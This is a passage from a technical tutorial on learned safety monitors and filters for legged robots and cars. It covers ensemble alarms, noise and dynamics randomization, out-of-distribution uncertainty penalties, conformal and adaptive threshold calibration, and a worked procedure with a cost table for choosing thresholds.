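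Used as an alarm, this method sounds whenever either network warns. Suppose each network misses 10% of doomed states and raises false alarms in 5% of safe ones. If their errors are independent, the pair misses 1% of doomed states and raises false alarms in 9.75% of safe ones. If they miss the same states, the pair still misses 10%. Networks that learn from the same simulator and read the same sensors are likely to share many of their misses, so the pair's actual miss rate would be somewhere between 1% and 10%.

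Making a single estimator's threshold more sensitive also reduces misses but raises false alarms. An agreement rule therefore justifies its second network only if it misses fewer unsafe states than a single estimator does at the same false-alarm rate on the same data. For example, the outcome-trained monitor of Sun and colleagues missed 3.5% of unsafe states when its threshold allowed false alarms in 11.7% of safe ones.

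### Training for noise and varied dynamics

A designer can make a value less sensitive to sensor errors by adding realistic noise to the network's inputs during training. The targets should still use the clean signals, because noise in the safety signal inflates every maximum. The network then learns the average value over all the true states that could have produced a reading. For example, a robot might be able to recover from a lean only below a certain limit. A reading exactly at that limit gets a value just above zero, about halfway between the values for falling (+1) and barely recovering (about −0.85). This makes the abrupt boundary gradual, and the designer sets how much caution to apply within it by choosing the alarm threshold.

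Chen and colleagues attribute the balance result to noisy sensors, but they do not list added sensor noise among the variations they used to train the physical robot's walking policy. They stack the last five readings, which can reduce independent errors by a factor of up to 2.2 but does not reduce a constant offset.

A team that randomizes its simulator's dynamics has more reason to use a long horizon or a network with memory. If the simulator draws a new friction value for each episode and the network can't observe it, friction becomes a hidden state that lasts for the whole recording. One-step learning then behaves as though the floor changed at every step, as in the earlier example of firm and slippery floors.

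The variation also has to include the failures that matter. Sun and colleagues' monitor did badly on high-friction floors because its training data lacked the falls that happen there. They describe an efficient way to find such weak spots. After each round of training, they measured the monitor's errors on held-out states, then sampled new trajectories densely where the errors were large and sparsely elsewhere. With 7,339 labelled states from 54 simulated trajectories, the monitor recognized 87.9% of unsafe states. Uniform sampling from 54 trajectories used 12,564 labels to reach 89.2%. With 7,212 uniform labels from only 30 trajectories, the monitor recognized 78.3%, though having fewer trajectories may explain part of that gap.

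Feng and colleagues train their safety filter against the worst disturbance. For a simulated racing car, the network receives an overhead image of the track, the car's own motion and a number between 0 and 0.3 that sets the strength of the assumed disturbance, so the operator can make the filter more or less cautious without retraining it. Across 50 trials of 40 s, at a strength of 0.1, the filtered car never collided. Without the filter, it collided in 56% of trials on the training tracks and 48% on new ones.

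They then fine-tuned the networks for smaller tracks and moved the filter to a physical model car. The strength was set to 0.2, and the control loop had a delay of about 50 ms. The car completed ten laps of a new track without a collision, while the unfiltered car had three collisions in its first lap. These comparisons were against using no filter, so they show the effect of the filter as a whole but not how much the worst-case training adds. Zero collisions in 50 trials is also compatible with a true collision rate of up to 6%.

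Worst-case targets can't come from recordings alone, because the recorded disturbances were not the worst possible. The value also assumes the best available response, so a monitor for a particular controller would need the same adversarial training with that controller held fixed.

### Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe

No simulator or data set covers every hazard, and a learned model may make confident but wrong predictions about the hazards left out. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car. The training data never showed the car entering one of two forbidden regions. When the learned model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that region, it showed the car jumping to a safe place elsewhere. A safety value trained on such predictions would rate the manoeuvre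 as safe.

One method trains several networks to predict a probability distribution over the next latent state, then measures their disagreement as the entropy (spread) of the combined predictions minus the average entropy of the individual ones. If every network predicts the same broad distribution, the difference is zero, because the predictions agree that the outcome is random. If each network predicts a narrow distribution in a different place, the difference is large, which suggests that the training data did not cover the situation.

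The disagreement u then becomes part of the safety signal. With the signs used here, the new signal is

max( ℓ(z), κ(u − ε) ),

where z is the latent state, κ is a positive scale factor and ε is the largest acceptable disagreement. The signal is positive if the model predicts a known hazard or if its prediction is too uncertain. A filter that uses the resulting safety value steers away before the robot reaches unfamiliar territory. Seo and colleagues tested this in simulation and on a real robot arm, including in a game of Jenga.

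They choose ε from held-out recordings so that the filter accepts at least a set share of familiar situations. This limits unnecessary interventions but does not guarantee that the filter detects unfamiliar situations, since by definition there are no recordings of those to calibrate on. The method can also keep a robot out of places that are new but harmless.

### Calibrating the alarm threshold

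Seo and colleagues set ε with conformal prediction, which uses a predictor's errors on past cases to bound its error on the next one. The same technique can set an alarm threshold without retraining. Suppose a team has 39 recorded falls that it did not use in training, and wants to miss at most 5% of future falls. For each recorded fall, the team notes the highest value the model gave between the push and the last useful moment for a warning, say 0.3 s before the violation. It then sets the threshold at the second-lowest of these 39 scores. A new fall is equally likely to take any of the 40 places in the ranking, so the probability that it scores below the threshold is at most 2 in 40, or 5%.

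The method makes no assumption about how good the model is, but it needs at least 19 falls to limit the miss rate to 5% and at least 99 to limit it to 1%. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so the true miss rate for a single set can be above or below the limit. With 39 falls, it is typically within about three percentage points of 5%.

The ranking argument assumes that the old falls and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. Individual time steps are not exchangeable because each reading depends on the one before, so the team has to count whole recordings. Seo and colleagues do the same, reducing each trajectory to a single score before calibrating.

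Distribution shift breaks exchangeability even between whole recordings. For example, suppose the scores of simulated falls are normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A threshold of 0.17 misses 5% of them. If the physical robot's noisier readings lower every score by 0.2, the same threshold misses 26%. A new controller, a different floor or a worn joint can have the same effect, and practitioners can't detect it from the calibration data.

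Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, deal with shift by adjusting the margin while the machine runs. At each step, their filter predicts the safety value of the task controller's next action. One step later, it computes a one-step target from the new observation and records how much more dangerous the outcome was than predicted. It adds a margin to each new prediction, chosen so that a share αₜ of the past errors exceed it, and hands control to a cautious policy when the total crosses the alarm threshold. Then it updates the share:

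αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, α is the fraction of steps on which the designer will accept such an error, and η is a learning rate. With their settings of α = 0.2 and η = 0.05 for a simulated car, αₜ falls by 0.04 after each error that exceeds the margin, which widens the margin, and rises by 0.01 after every other step. These changes cancel out when the error exceeds the margin on one step in five, so the long-run rate approaches 20% for any sequence of data, exchangeable or not. If αₜ starts at 0.2, the rate is within 1.7 percentage points of 20% after 1,000 steps.

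In tests with random changes to the car's speed and steering, the adaptive filter averaged 2.4 unsafe steps per run, compared with 3.4 for a fixed threshold. In a harder driving task with movable obstacles, the fixed threshold had 140 unsafe steps per 1,000, and the adaptive filter had 20 to 54, depending on α. At α = 0.4, the adaptive filter had 44 unsafe steps while using the cautious policy for 416 steps, compared with 435 for the fixed threshold, so the improvement did not come simply from intervening more.

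The method is limited because it uses the learned value to determine which steps count as unsafe. Its guarantee covers the difference between one estimate and the next, so a value that is wrongly safe throughout a fall passes the check until the measured signal starts to rise. Because the guarantee is an average over time, the errors can also cluster in the second before a violation. The method can correct a value whose predictions have become unreliable, but checking whether those predictions were right in the first place requires recorded outcomes.

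### Choosing λ on real recordings

Suppose a team has caught a humanoid in a harness during 100 falls and recorded 20 hours of ordinary walking, all with the controller it plans to deploy. The team uses 40 falls and half of the walking to choose λ, 39 falls to calibrate the threshold, and the rest for a final test. It doesn't split any recording between these sets, because neighbouring time steps of the same fall are nearly identical and would make the test too easy.

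1. **Pick the candidates.** If falls take 0.5 to 2 s, the time-to-failure rule gives λ from 0.96 to 0.99. A hidden push with a correlation time of 20 steps gives 0.974 to 0.985. The team could train λ = 0, 0.5, 0.96, 0.98 and 0.99, as well as a network that learns from complete outcomes.
2. **Train to convergence.** Every model gets the same data and loss, and several random seeds. The team doubles the number of updates until the alarm times on held-out recordings stop changing. At the same δ, λ = 0 and λ = 0.5 should end up almost equal.
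3. **Equalize the false alarms.** The team adjusts each model's threshold until it raises, say, one false alarm per hour of walking. It counts separate alarms rather than time steps, since an alarm that lasts one second would otherwise count 50 times.
4. **Compare the misses.** An alarm counts only if it leaves enough time to respond, such as 0.3 s. All models face the same 40 falls, so the informative ones are those that one model catches and another misses. If two models differ on ten falls, a split of 9 to 1 or worse would occur by chance about 2% of the time, but a split of 8 to 2 or worse about 11% of the time.

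If no λ is clearly best, a sensible tie-breaker is how much warning each one gives before the worst falls, since an average can hide a few very late alarms.

Using the same false-alarm rate in step 3 makes the comparison fair, but that rate may not be the best for deployment, because the best rate depends on how harmful each kind of error is. The next table applies two assumed penalties to the thresholds that Sun and colleagues tested in simulation. It gives the total penalty per 10,000 states, assuming that 1% of states are unsafe and that a false alarm has a penalty of 1 unit.

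| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss costs 100 | Cost if a miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 18.5% | 1.1% | 1,961 | 18,593 |
| 0.55 | 10.9% | 3.2% | 1,401 | 11,175 |
| 0.53 | 6.0% | 6.4% | **1,231** | 6,586 |
| 0.51 | 3.5% | 11.7% | 1,510 | 4,696 |
| 0.49 | 1.6% | 21.4% | 2,279 | **3,683** |
| 0.47 | 0.6% | 38.0% | 3,819 | 4,377 |

The best threshold is 0.53 if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.49 if it is 1,000 times as bad. Sun and colleagues point out that at 0.47 the monitor recognizes more than 99% of unsafe states, and argue that this meets SIL 2, an industrial standard of reliability. But 0.47 is not the best threshold under either weighting, because the robot would stop in more than a third of safe states. The 99% figure also comes from simulated states, so it does not establish the reliability of the whole safety system on a real robot.

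After the team sets a threshold from the costs, it checks that threshold against the 39 calibration falls. If the conformal threshold for the desired miss rate is lower, the team should use it instead. The team then measures misses and false alarms once on the recordings reserved for the final test. It repeats the calibration whenever the controller, the sensors or the floor changes.

Models rejected in the comparison can still be useful. In a deterministic system with fully trained values, the fixed point for a long horizon is never below the one for a short horizon at the same δ. If only the long-horizon value signals danger, the hazard is most likely too distant to affect the short-horizon value, and the robot can slow down while it has time. Distance can't explain a danger signal from the short-horizon value alone. Noise, hidden state or an unfamiliar situation may have caused an error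 in one of the networks, and the robot should treat its safety estimate as unreliable.

Some disagreement is normal, so the team should measure its usual size on ordinary walking and count any extra stops it causes towards the same false-alarm limit. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement because both networks learned from the same simulator and can make the same mistake. Recordings where the networks disagree are good candidates for the next round of labelling and training, like the states where Sun and colleagues found large errors.
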